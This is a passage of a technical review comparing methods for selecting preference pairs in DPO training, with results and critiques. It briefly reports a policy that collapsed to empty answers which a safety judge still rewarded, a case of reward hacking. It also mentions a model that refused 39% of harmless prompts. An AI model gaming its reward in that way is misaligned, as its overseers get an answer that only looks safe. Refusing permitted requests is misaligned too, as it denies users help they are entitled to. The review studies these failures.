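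Ordinary DPO works fairly well despite wrong labels as long as they remain a minority. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that when 40% of labels were flipped at random, DPO's accuracy at ranking pairs fell from 63.6% to 55.2%. A selection rule could produce a similar share of wrong labels among the pairs it selects, even if only 5% of labels in the full dataset are wrong.

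Real datasets may contain more than 5% flipped labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) introduces a method that estimates during training how likely each label is to be flipped. In a check on 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs, an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. This figure isn't a rate of wrong labels, because some disagreements must be the reward model's errors and others may reflect differences in taste.

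The same experiments show that mislabelled pairs are hard to find. After the researchers deliberately flipped 20% of the labels, the average estimated probability of a flip was 0.47 for those pairs and 0.20 for the rest. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher estimate than an unflipped one 73% of the time. In the bell-curve example, a model that is right on about 67% of pairs would separate flipped and unflipped pairs equally well, so the 70% column is probably more realistic for UltraFeedback.

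Rules that favour easy pairs benefit from the same effect. At 90% accuracy, dropping the half of the data with the lowest margins removes more than 99% of the flipped labels, and at 70% accuracy it removes about 84%. Some of Selective DPO's gain may therefore come from cleaner labels, even if its inventors are right that hard pairs are not usually errors.

### Changing the weight instead of the selection

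Wu and colleagues designed SAGE's score to find "stable confident errors". Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, want misranked pairs to count for less. They cite the finding of Chen, Malladi and colleagues that DPO rarely corrects such pairs, and conclude that training should concentrate on pairs the model can already rank. FocalPO keeps every pair but multiplies the loss by a power of the confidence:

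L = −p^γ log p

Differentiating with respect to the margin gives the new gradient weight:

(1 − p) · p^γ · (1 + γ log p)

The first factor is DPO's own weight. The other two are close to 1 when p is high and shrink as p approaches zero. Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.05.

| Margin | DPO weight | FocalPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
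| 1 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At the value of γ that Liu and colleagues use, FocalPO's weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, although they describe it as a bell-shaped curve that is highest near zero. A pair with a margin of −3 still gets 1.5 times the weight of a pair with a margin of zero, compared with 1.9 times under DPO. FocalPO therefore reduces DPO's emphasis on misranked pairs without reversing it, and it gives learned pairs almost as little weight as DPO does. Only extreme errors lose most of their weight. Below a margin of about −20 the weight becomes negative, so training would push the model further towards the rejected response.

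With an instruction-tuned Llama model, FocalPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 48.2% to 54.7%, and the Arena-Hard win rate from 33.1% to 34.6%. With a Mistral model, the gains were 1.9 and 0.7 points. The Mistral runs used a β of 0.01, so a response pair reaches a margin of −3 only after a log-probability shift of 300. If margins stayed between −0.5 and 0.5, FocalPO's weights were 5 to 9% lower than DPO's, which has little more effect than slightly lowering the learning rate.

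Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, multiplying the loss by 1 − p so that misranked pairs count for more, and this did worse than DPO. The reversed version changes the weights much more, because it uses an exponent of 1 instead of 0.05. It cuts the weight of a pair with a margin of 3 to less than a tenth of its DPO value. A very strong emphasis on errors can therefore do harm on data with AI-rated preferences, but a mild one might not.

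Gate-DPO, the method in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, responds to a different problem. DPO can keep pushing down a rejected response that the policy would almost never produce, which tends to lower the probability of other responses as well, including the chosen one. Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate:

g = σ(α(s − τ))

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the rejected response's tokens. With the default settings (α = 50 and τ = 0.10), the gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2, but only 0.08 when s is 0.05.

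The gate also changes the margin inside the loss. Suppose the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0.5, the rejected one has −4, and the gate is 0.08. In DPO, the margin is 4.5, and both responses get a weight of 0.01. The gate reduces the effective margin to about 0.8, so the chosen response gets a weight of 0.31 and the rejected one about 0.02. SAGE would probably drop this saturated pair, but Gate-DPO uses it to raise the probability of the chosen response.

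The gate does not treat misranked pairs differently from other pairs. If the policy has made a rejected response more likely but the response is still improbable in absolute terms, the gate weakens the gradient that would lower its probability again.

In the Pythia-410M runs, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9 on average and that of unrelated responses by 27.6. With the gate, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by 1.2 and that of unrelated ones fell by only 1.4, though the separation between chosen and rejected responses grew less (8.5 against 14.5). It is less certain that the answers improved. Two GPT models preferred the gated versions in 52 to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts, and the experiments included no standard benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2.

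### Selecting by direction

All these methods score each pair separately, so they can select thousands of redundant pairs. *DOG-DPO* instead represents a safety pair by the difference between the embeddings of its two responses. It finds the main directions in which these differences vary in the largest of five datasets, then adds directions specific to each of the others. It builds the subset one pair at a time, mostly favouring pairs that add a direction the subset doesn't yet cover, using the same determinant criterion as D-optimal design.

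The next table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Robustness is the average share of attacks that fail, and utility is the average score on two tests of truthfulness and toxicity.

| Training data | Robustness | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.746 | 0.525 |
| 30,000 random pairs | 0.811 | 0.541 |
| 30,000 pairs selected for diversity | 0.966 | 0.576 |
| All 259,000 pairs | 0.977 | 0.603 |

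The selected 11.6% of pairs produced 95% of the full dataset's gain in robustness and 66% of its gain in utility, whereas random pairs produced 28% and 21%. Random pairs did much better with an 8-billion-parameter model, where they cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack, from 81.7% to 6.5%. Diverse pairs cut it to 0.2%.

Diversity mattered most when the subset was small. With 10,000 pairs, ranking pairs only by signal strength gave a robustness of 0.908, compared with 0.956 for the diverse selection. With 30,000 pairs, the two scores were almost equal.

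The method cannot detect a flipped label from the shared directions, because it squares each difference and so gives the same value when the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. This may do little harm in safety data, where the two responses usually differ sharply, but it would matter for more subjective preferences.

### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in several ways that could each change which pairs look best.

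| Method | What scores the pairs | Source of the preferences | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO | Copies of the starting model, trained on the other half of the data | Mostly AI ratings | 50% |
| BeeS | A small model trained on 2,000 pairs, and a reward model | Human choices and AI ratings | About 2 to 10% |
| Smallest margins | A separate model that has finished preference training | Human choices and automatic ratings | 10% |
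| SAGE | The policy during training | Checked final answers | 40 to 100% of each pool |

The share of the dataset kept for training could explain much of the conflict over misranked pairs. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues kept the roughly 3% of pairs with the most negative margins and found the results disastrous. Qi and colleagues kept 10%, chosen by nearly the same rule, and found them slightly better than random pairs. In the bell-curve example, the smaller subset contains a higher proportion of wrong labels, and the collapse at 5% on SHP is consistent with this explanation. However, the scoring models and policies also differed, so confirming it would require a test that varies only the share kept.

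The meaning of a negative margin also depends on the scoring model. SAGE's margins come from the policy, so a negative one may only mean that the policy hasn't learned the pair yet. Selective DPO's scoring models have already trained on half the dataset, so if they still rank a pair against its label, an error or an unusual preference is more likely. The model that Qi and colleagues use has its own biases. If it overrates long answers, for example, training another policy on the pairs it gets wrong could reduce that bias in the policy.

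SAGE can safely favour confident errors because its labels are based on checked answers, so when the policy strongly disagrees with a label, the policy is nearly always wrong. When labels are opinions about which of two answers reads better, there may be no fact to settle the disagreement, so it is safer to give such pairs less weight, as FocalPO does.

The effect of model capacity is harder to separate from that of label noise. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes on pairs sorted from easy to hard, and estimated that performance peaked after 64% of the data for the 3B model and 81% for the 14B model. They conclude that larger models can learn from harder pairs. But a larger model may also rank pairs more accurately, which concentrates the wrong labels at the end. In the bell-curve example, the hardest fifth of the data contains 55% of the flipped labels at 70% accuracy and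 94% at 90% accuracy. If each model size supplied its own ranking, the larger model would have to drop fewer pairs to remove the errors, even if capacity had no effect on which pairs it could learn from.

The best selection method can also depend on the benchmark. Training the reward model on only the smallest-margin pairs from Skywork, rather than the full dataset, raised its RewardBench score on difficult chat questions from 68.9 to 77.9 but lowered its reasoning score from 83.5 to 61.4. In the *DOG-DPO* experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with Selective DPO resisted almost every attack but also refused 39% of harmless prompts in one test.

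## Must the selection follow the model as it trains?

Selective DPO ranks the pairs once, before training starts, while SAGE ranks them with the current policy during training. Every policy margin is zero at the first step, so a static method has to rely on another model's scores. A dynamic method can use the policy's own margins, but it has to keep scoring pairs. The repeated scoring is worthwhile only if a pair's value changes during training in ways that developers couldn't have predicted.

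### How much the ranking of pairs changes

Wu and colleagues measured this drift with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They scored all 4,134 pairs at steps 50, 150 and 250, and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between early and late checkpoints fell below 0.5.

If the correlation between scores at step 50 and step 250 were exactly 0.5 and the scores followed a joint normal distribution, about 61% of the pairs in the top 40% at step 50 would still be there at step 250, compared with 40% by chance. Only about a third of the top 10% would still be in the top 10%. Drift therefore matters more for methods that keep a small share of the data.

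This test scored pairs by the ratio for a single margin, which ranks them in the same order as their margins. The result therefore means that many pairs changed places in that order. SAGE's actual score also divides by response length, which never changes, so its ranking may have drifted less.

Some drift is expected because a pair becomes easier once the policy has trained on it. At 16 pairs per step, an ordinary shuffled run would have used 800 pairs by step 50, or 19% of the dataset, and 97% by step 250. At step 50, those 800 pairs would look easier than the rest only because the policy had already trained on them.

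If each pair had a fixed difficulty, and training on a pair raised its margin by the same amount for every pair, the rank correlation between steps 50 and 250 could not fall below about 0.66, however large that amount was. This effect alone therefore cannot explain all of the measured drift. The policy may also learn more from some pairs than from others, and training on one pair moves the margins of related pairs. The ranking at step 50 could also be largely due to chance, because the margins are still tiny.

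Two measurements would help separate these causes. Wu and colleagues could keep a few hundred pairs out of training and calculate the same correlation for them, since any drift in their scores could not come from training on those pairs. They could also repeat the run with another random seed and compare the two rankings at step 50. If the rankings disagreed, the low correlation with step 250 would mostly reflect noise in the early scores.

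In *Adaptive Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) tracked the DPO losses of 16 pairs from step 0 to step 30,000 and found that their relative difficulty shifted. At step 0, every loss is 0.69, so the pairs have no order. If the run used batches of 64 from the Anthropic dataset, 30,000 steps would be about 12 passes through the data. The policy could then have trained on each of the 16 pairs many times, so this evidence has the same problem.

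Even real drift doesn't always require dynamic selection. Gao and colleagues found that models learned held-out pairs in a very similar order from run to run. If the drift is that repeatable, a developer could record it in one run and use it as a fixed schedule for the next.

### How SamS chooses half of each batch

Huang and colleagues propose a method called SamS, short for Sample Scheduling, which trains a small network, the scheduler, alongside the policy. They treat selection as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options based on a description of each, then observes a reward for its choices. Each training step has four parts:

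1. The program draws 64 pairs at random and runs the policy forward on all of them. This gives their losses and the policy's hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next.
2. It uses the new losses to calculate the reward for the previous step's selection, and trains the scheduler on that reward.
3. The scheduler reads the hidden states and predicts a reward for each of the 64 pairs.
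4. The program keeps the 32 pairs with the highest predictions and runs the backward pass only on those.

The SamS scheduler learns one step late because its reward depends on how well the policy performs after the update. The forward pass on the next batch measures this anyway, so SamS needs no extra forward passes through the policy.

The scheduler has three components. An encoder, which Huang and colleagues train beforehand and then freeze, turns the hidden states from all layers into one vector per pair. An exploitation network uses the vector to predict the reward, and an exploration network predicts the error in that prediction. SamS adds a multiple of the predicted error to the score, so it can try pairs whose reward the exploitation network may have underestimated. In a test with Pythia-2.8B, removing the exploration network lowered accuracy at ranking test pairs from 67% to 65%.

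At each step, the scheduler also trains on 32 randomly chosen earlier batches, which keeps it from overfitting to the latest one. The rewards for these earlier batches come from older versions of the policy, so the scheduler lags somewhat behind the current policy.

### What the scheduler learns to prefer

The reward combines a score for the whole batch with a score for each pair. The batch score uses the exponential of the DPO loss. Since the loss is −log p,

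e^L = 1/p = 1 + e^(−m)

The program sums this over the previous batch, using the losses from before the update, then subtracts the same sum for the new batch, using the losses from after the update. It divides the difference by the larger of the two sums. A positive score is supposed to mean that the last selection improved the policy.

But the two sums come from different pairs, so the score also depends on which batch was easier. Suppose the average of 1/p falls from 2.0 to 1.6 over a run of 900 steps, and individual pairs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. One step then lowers the average by about 0.0004, while two random batches of 64 typically differ by about 0.09, about 200 times as much. It would take about 40,000 steps of averaging to reduce this noise to the size of one step's improvement. All 32 selected pairs also get the same batch score, so we can't tell from it which of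 them helped.

The score for each pair is the sum of two terms, both rescaled between 0 and 1. The first rises with the pair's margin, and the second rises as the chosen response becomes less probable. Huang and colleagues want large margins to avoid ambiguous or mislabelled pairs. They want improbable chosen responses because DPO tends to make the chosen responses in difficult pairs even less probable. Because the batch score is noisy, these two terms probably determine most of what the scheduler learns, though the ablations don't test the parts of the reward separately.

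The next table gives illustrative scores for four pairs and shows how SAGE would treat pairs of equal length.

| Pair | Margin term | Improbability term | SamS pair score | SAGE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, chosen response improbable | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | Low |
| Learned, chosen response probable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | Low |
| Misranked, chosen response improbable | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | High |
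| Misranked, chosen response probable | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | High |

SamS and SAGE both adapt their selection to the policy as it trains, but they would often choose opposite pairs from the same batch. SamS rewards large margins, whereas SAGE favours negative ones. SamS also tends to favour long responses, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and long responses therefore count as improbable. SAGE divides its score by length and favours short responses.

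### What SamS achieved

In the main experiments, the starting models generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent. The random control trains on a random half of each batch.

| Model | Full DPO | Random half | SamS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 33.6 |
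| Llama 3 8B | 40.3 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, stronger reward model | 48.2 | 46.0 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, stronger reward model | 70.4 | 66.1 | 70.8 |

SamS beat the random half by 4.7 to 8.4 points and full DPO by 0.4 to 6.8 points. With 805 questions, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so only the Mistral result is clearly better than full DPO. According to the paper's checklist, all results are averages over ten seeds, but the tables don't include standard deviations.

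Mistral's raw win rate rose even more, from 24.9% with DPO to 36.2% with SamS. The raw rate was below the length-corrected rate with DPO but above it with SamS, which suggests that SamS made the model's answers longer. This would fit SamS's tendency to select pairs with long chosen responses.

Huang and colleagues warn that SamS helps less when the preference data is better, but their evidence from Llama is mixed. When they used the stronger reward model, the gain in raw win rate over full DPO shrank from 2.6 to 0.7 points, while the length-corrected gain grew from 1.9 to 3.3 points.

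They also tested Pythia-2.8B with 20% of the preference labels flipped. The table shows approximate accuracy on test pairs.

| Dataset | DPO, original labels | DPO, 20% flipped | SamS, original labels | SamS, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 64% | 58% | 67% | 64% |
| SHP | 68% | 64% | 70% | 68% |

With a fifth of the labels flipped, SamS did about as well as DPO did on the original data. This could be because SamS tends to select pairs with large margins. In the bell-curve example, if the policy ranks the better response higher in 64% of pairs, 11% of labels would be flipped in the half with the largest margins and 29% in the other half. A filter applied once before training could also remove many flipped labels, but the test did not include one.

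Accuracy also depends on the share of each batch that SamS keeps. On the Anthropic dialogues, it was 63% when SamS kept a quarter of each batch, 67% at half, 68% at three quarters and 64% with every pair. Accuracy was highest when SamS dropped only a quarter of the pairs, so SamS may help mainly by leaving out bad pairs.

SamS reduced peak memory use by about 18%, because the backward pass covers fewer pairs, but a run took about as long as with ordinary DPO. By the earlier compute estimates, reusing the forward pass and dropping half of the pairs should save a third of the computation. Training and running the scheduler seems to have offset that saving.

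### Keeping pairs near the average margin

A simpler form of dynamic selection came a year earlier. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, a different group from the one behind SAGE, filter each batch with a formula that needs no additional network. The program keeps a running average M₀ of the margins and gives a pair with margin M the weight

exp[−(M − M₀)² / (2σ²)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the margins. As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains, the program then draws a smaller batch at random, with each pair's chance proportional to its weight. A pair two standard deviations from the average has 14% of the weight of a pair at the average, and at three standard deviations it has only 1%. Wu, Xie and colleagues argue that pairs with very large margins have little left to teach, and that very negative margins may come from wrong labels.

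Because M₀ changes as the policy learns, a pair's weight can fall even if its own margin stays the same. Suppose σ is 1 and the policy never learns a certain pair, so its margin stays at zero. The pair has full weight at the start, but only 14% once the average margin has reached 2. β-DPO treats a pair whose margin falls behind the average as a probable outlier, while SAGE would rank it increasingly high relative to the others.

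β-DPO also changes β from batch to batch:

β = β₀ [1 + α(average margin of the batch − M₀)]

A batch with unusually large margins gets a higher β, which is meant to make the policy change more cautiously. This rule comes from an experiment in which raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33% when the two responses in a pair were similar in quality, while a higher β helped when they differed more. The paper reports improvements of more than 10% with several Pythia models, but these come from the filter and the changing β together, so they don't show how much the filter contributes.

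### Comparing static and dynamic selection

Huang and colleagues compared SamS with Selective DPO, which chooses its pairs before training. Selective DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 41.7%, close to SamS's 42.2% with Llama 3. Combining the two gave 46.5%.

Combining the two methods gave a win rate above 43.6%, the sum of full DPO's 40.3% and the methods' separate gains of 1.4 and 1.9 points. This suggests that the methods complement each other rather than remove the same pairs for the same reasons. One possible reason is that Selective DPO first removes reliably bad pairs, so the scheduler can choose among the rest with less noise in its reward.

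But this comparison doesn't show that timing made the difference. Both methods favour large margins, but they compute them with different models, and only SamS also uses the probability of the chosen response. The combination also trains on fewer pairs. If Selective DPO kept its usual half, only a quarter of the dataset reached the backward pass. A fairer control would apply Selective DPO and then drop a random half of each batch. Another would add the improbability term to Selective DPO's score before training.

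SamS also needs much less computation, because Selective DPO has to train six scoring models first.

The revised SAGE paper also compares static and dynamic rules on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. One dynamic rule, which the first version did not include in its comparisons, keeps the pairs with the highest NCA loss. Another selects pairs by the similarity of their gradients. The table gives each rule's average accuracy in percent, from a single run. The last column leaves out the two small tests, AIME24 and AMC23.

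| Selection rule | Type | Eight tests | Six larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | – | 36.0 | 42.6 |
| Random subset | – | 35.4 | 42.5 |
| Gradient norm | Static | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| Log-probability | Static | 34.6 | 42.3 |
| Highest NCA loss | Dynamic | 36.3 | 43.2 |
| Gradient similarity | Dynamic | 36.6 | 43.5 |
| SAGE | Dynamic | 37.5 | 43.7 |

All three dynamic rules did better than both static ones. But the rules also differ in what they measure, so timing may not explain the gap. For example, if the gradient norms came from the untrained policy, every pair had the same slope in the loss, so only the length of the reward gradients could affect the ranking.

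Wu and colleagues say SAGE's 1.1-point lead over the loss rule confirms that a high loss doesn't make a pair useful when its curvature is high. But about two thirds of that lead comes from AIME24 and AMC23. On the six larger tests, the lead is 0.5 points, about as much as two single runs typically differ by chance. Choosing pairs by their current loss may therefore give most of SAGE's benefit.

A newer method, for personalized writing, replaces the responses themselves as the policy changes. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, have a model write several candidate responses and use an outside measure q to rate how well each suits the user. They estimate how much a DPO update on a pair would raise the expected rating, which is roughly proportional to

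(1 − σ(m)) (w⁺q⁺ − w⁻q⁻)

q⁺ and q⁻ are the ratings of the preferred and the other response, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the policy's probabilities for those responses divided by the reference model's. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the margin m is 0, so the best pair is the one with the largest difference in ratings. The ratios and the margin later change, which in theory is a reason to select pairs again.

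Their method, GAP-DPO, therefore generates new candidates every epoch from a policy close to the current one and selects pairs from them. This should also keep the ratios from growing too large. If the log-probability of a long response rises by 10, its ratio is about 22,000, which overwhelms any difference in ratings. Jin and colleagues also propose a version of the rule without the ratios. They report consistent gains over standard DPO variants, but that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of reselecting pairs every epoch from the benefit of choosing them by their ratings.

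Researchers could test whether selection must follow the model by running a dynamic method once and recording which pairs it used at each step. They would then train a second model on the same sequence, starting from the same checkpoint but with a different random seed. A third model, the control, would use that new seed but select its own pairs dynamically. If the second model did as well as the third, the benefit would come from a good schedule, which developers could reuse. If it did worse, the selection would need to respond to the particular model being trained. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses similarly matched conditions for pairs generated during training, keeping the prompts, starting model and budget fixed while changing the selection rule and the judge.

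## Does selection help when the model generates its own pairs?

In online DPO, the responses and their labels don't exist until training produces them. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts, and the current policy generates several responses to each.
2. A selection rule picks which of these responses to compare.
3. A judge, which can be a person, a reward model or another language model, marks the better response in each selected pair.
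4. The program updates the policy with the DPO loss on the new pairs.

Eight responses to one prompt make 28 possible pairs. Uniform sampling draws each pair equally often, so "uniform" now refers to the policy's responses instead of a stored dataset. The selection rule also has to choose pairs before the judge labels them. It can use the size of the implicit reward difference, but not whether the judge's label will match the policy's ranking, so it can't select confident errors as SAGE does.

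### Drawing pairs in inverse proportion to curvature

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) analyses how the choice of pairs affects training speed in an idealized setting. The setting has one prompt, a short, fixed list of possible responses, and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. Every response has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model. Training uses the exact gradient, which averages over all possible pairs and labels, weighting each pair by its chance of being drawn.

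Shi and colleagues prove that training converges linearly with uniform sampling and quadratically with their own sampler. The error for a pair is the true difference in reward between its two responses minus the policy's margin, and training is finished when the error is zero for every pair. Under linear convergence, each step multiplies the error by a constant. If the constant is one half, an error of 0.1 falls to 0.05 and then to 0.025. Under quadratic convergence, each step roughly squares the error, so 0.1 falls to 0.01 and then to 0.0001.

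The difference comes from the curvature, p(1 − p). Averaged over the judge's possible labels, the push on a pair is σ(d) − σ(m), which for small errors is about

p(1 − p) · e

A tie therefore gets a push of 0.25e, and a pair with a true difference of 1 gets only 0.197e, so no single step size fully corrects both. But if the program draws each pair with probability proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], the curvature cancels and every pair's push is the same multiple of its error. One step of the right size then removes all the error except a remainder of order e².

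The formula for these probabilities also shows how to build the sampler:

1/[p(1 − p)] = 2 + e^m + e^(−m)

For the constant 2, the program draws both responses uniformly. For the two exponentials, it draws one response with more weight on high implicit rewards and the other with more weight on low ones. Shi and colleagues call this mixture DPO-Mix-P. A second version, DPO-Mix-R, uses the true rewards, which nobody has in practice.

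The mixture draws boundary pairs least often, but the difference is small. With true rewards between 0 and 1, the clearest possible pair should come up about 27% more often than a tie. Unlike importance sampling, the method doesn't reweight the pairs afterwards. This is harmless here because a policy with one parameter per response can match all the true reward differences at once, whatever the weights.

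The next table gives the largest error that the theorems allow after each step.

| Steps | Uniform sampling | DPO-Mix-P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000002 |

These are upper limits, and uniform sampling can do much better. Shi and colleagues prove that it is sometimes no better than linear, using an example of three responses with rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1. The three pairs have similar curvatures of 0.243, 0.224 and 0.197. In this example, with the step size from their upper bounds, uniform sampling leaves at most about 17% of a small error after each step, so an error of 0.1 shrinks to at most about 0.017 after one step and 0.003 after two. The quadratic sampler is faster, but uniform sampling needs only a few more steps to reach any accuracy that would matter for a language model.

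### What remains of the theory in practice

Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of pairs, which adds noise. With noise of scale s (below 1/576), the theorems guarantee a typical error of at most 14s after about log₂(1/s) steps. If s is 0.001, the error is at most 0.014 after nine steps. With noise, the guaranteed convergence is only linear. For DPO-Mix-P, the guarantee also requires rejecting some of the pairs with margins above 1 or below −1. Shi and colleagues don't prove that uniform sampling is slower under noise, and they leave the question open. In their simulations with 20 responses, the mixed samplers still beat uniform sampling, though less clearly than with exact gradients.

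For a language model, uniform sampling would be useless because almost all possible texts are gibberish. Shi and colleagues therefore sample from the policy instead. In some pairs, both responses come from the current policy. In the others, the first response comes from a distribution proportional to π_θ^1.5 · π_ref^(−0.5), which exaggerates what training has changed, and the second from one proportional to π_θ^0.5 · π_ref^0.5, which lies halfway between the policy and the reference model. Their implementation approximates both distributions with a weighted sum of the two models' scores for each token, using the exponents as weights.

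They tested this sampler with a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on safety prompts (Safe-RLHF) and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions (Iterative-Prompt). Training had three rounds, each with newly generated responses. The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model on test prompts, with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
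|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 79.0 ± 0.9 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.9 |
| One from each | 78.7 ± 0.2 | 82.1 ± 1.3 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7 ± 0.8 | 84.4 ± 1.7 |

Shi and colleagues emphasize gains of 7.4 and 5.4 points over the first row. Most of this improvement comes from generating responses with the current policy, which adds 5.0 and 4.5 points by itself. The mixed sampler adds another 2.4 and 0.9 points, and the 0.9-point gain could easily be chance. Shi and colleagues used the same reward model to label the pairs and to determine the win rates, and they acknowledge that they didn't test on open benchmarks.

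The mixture proportions in the experiments also differ from the theory. For the reward scales used in training, the paper's formula gives 96% of pairs from the exaggerated and halfway distributions on Safe-RLHF and 61% on Iterative-Prompt, but Shi and colleagues used 70% and 100%. On Iterative-Prompt, they therefore never drew both responses from the plain policy, although in the simulations the advantage was stable only when the two kinds of pairs were mixed.

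### A theorem about large margins

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, also argue for fewer near-ties, concluding that DPO converges faster on pairs with a large and consistent margin in both the true reward and the policy's probabilities. Their theorem bounds the size of the smallest loss gradient reached within a given number of training steps. It assumes a softmax policy, stochastic gradients of limited length, and learning rates whose squares have a finite sum.

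Suppose a share γ of all possible pairs has large margins, and the program draws each of them μ times as often as uniform sampling would. One term of the bound is then proportional to

1 − cμγ

where c lies between 0.75 and 1 and depends on the curvature at the threshold for a large margin. If γ is 0.2 and c is 0.9, this factor is 0.82 under uniform sampling (μ = 1) and 0.64 if the program draws large-margin pairs twice as often.

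But the theorem, as printed in the February 2025 version, requires μ between 0 and 1. With μ in that range, the program would draw large-margin pairs less often than uniform sampling does, and the bound would get worse. At μ = 0.5, for example, the factor is 0.91. Su and colleagues' conclusion needs a μ above 1, so the printed range is probably a mistake.

Even with this correction, the theorem only weakly supports selecting such pairs. It defines a large margin by absolute value, so pairs that the policy confidently misranks also qualify, and "consistent" doesn't mean that the policy and the judge agree. No pair qualifies at the first step, when every policy margin is zero. Small gradients don't by themselves show that a policy is good, which also limited the evidence from SAGE's gradient norms.

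### Random pairs against selected pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests selection in online DPO. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, then trained each for 625 steps on pairs it generated itself. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback. The judges were a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa), a stronger one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver), and three versions of GPT-5.

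The two-stage selection rule follows a method that Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024, which Zhao and Jun list as one of two designed specifically for DPO. The rule first keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, estimated as their average negative log-probability. From the responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest absolute difference in implicit reward. The control uses the same number of labeled pairs, drawn at random.

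Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and selected pairs did in the other 10. With GPT-5 judges, which are probably the most reliable, random pairs did better every time. The table gives percentage win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Model and task | Judge | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
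| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 51.6 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 5.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 65.1 ± 3.1 |

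The 7-billion-parameter model hardly improved on its starting point when it trained on selected pairs.

A cycle of generating, selecting and training also took 20.2 times as long with selection as with random pairs (181 seconds versus 9). This ratio applies to automatic judges. If people needed an hour to label each batch, the extra three minutes would lengthen a cycle by only about 5%, and a selection rule that reduced the number of labels needed could still be worthwhile.

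### Why selection sometimes prevented collapse

Selection's clearest advantage was in preserving the models' general abilities, measured by average accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with the Beaver judge, accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points with random pairs and by +0.06 ± 0.36 points with selected pairs.

The large standard deviation suggests that the average loss comes from only one of the three seeds. The figures fit one run that lost about 28 points and two that barely changed. The paper describes such a collapse with this model and judge, in which the policy's answers averaged 206 characters at the start and 59 after 200 steps, when 10 of 16 sampled answers were empty. From step 500 all of them were empty, yet the judge still preferred them to the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time. The policy could satisfy the judge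 this way because an empty answer is harmless.

The entropy filter may protect against this failure. An empty answer has a negative log-probability close to zero once the policy produces it reliably, so prompts with empty answers fall to the bottom of the ranking and the program stops training on them.

But selection didn't always prevent collapse. On UltraFeedback, with Llama-3.2-3B and the DeBERTa judge, selected pairs lowered accuracy by 9.42 ± 18.90 points, while random pairs raised it by 1.11 ± 0.57. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. If each of these nine drops reflects one collapsed run, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to selection about a quarter of the time.

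### Are random pairs good, or was the rule bad?

The researchers attribute their result to the quality of the random pairs. The current policy's responses already show what it tends to do, so almost any comparison between them is informative. They add that modern models have learned so much from pre-training that alignment mainly changes their style, and a broad random sample is enough for that.

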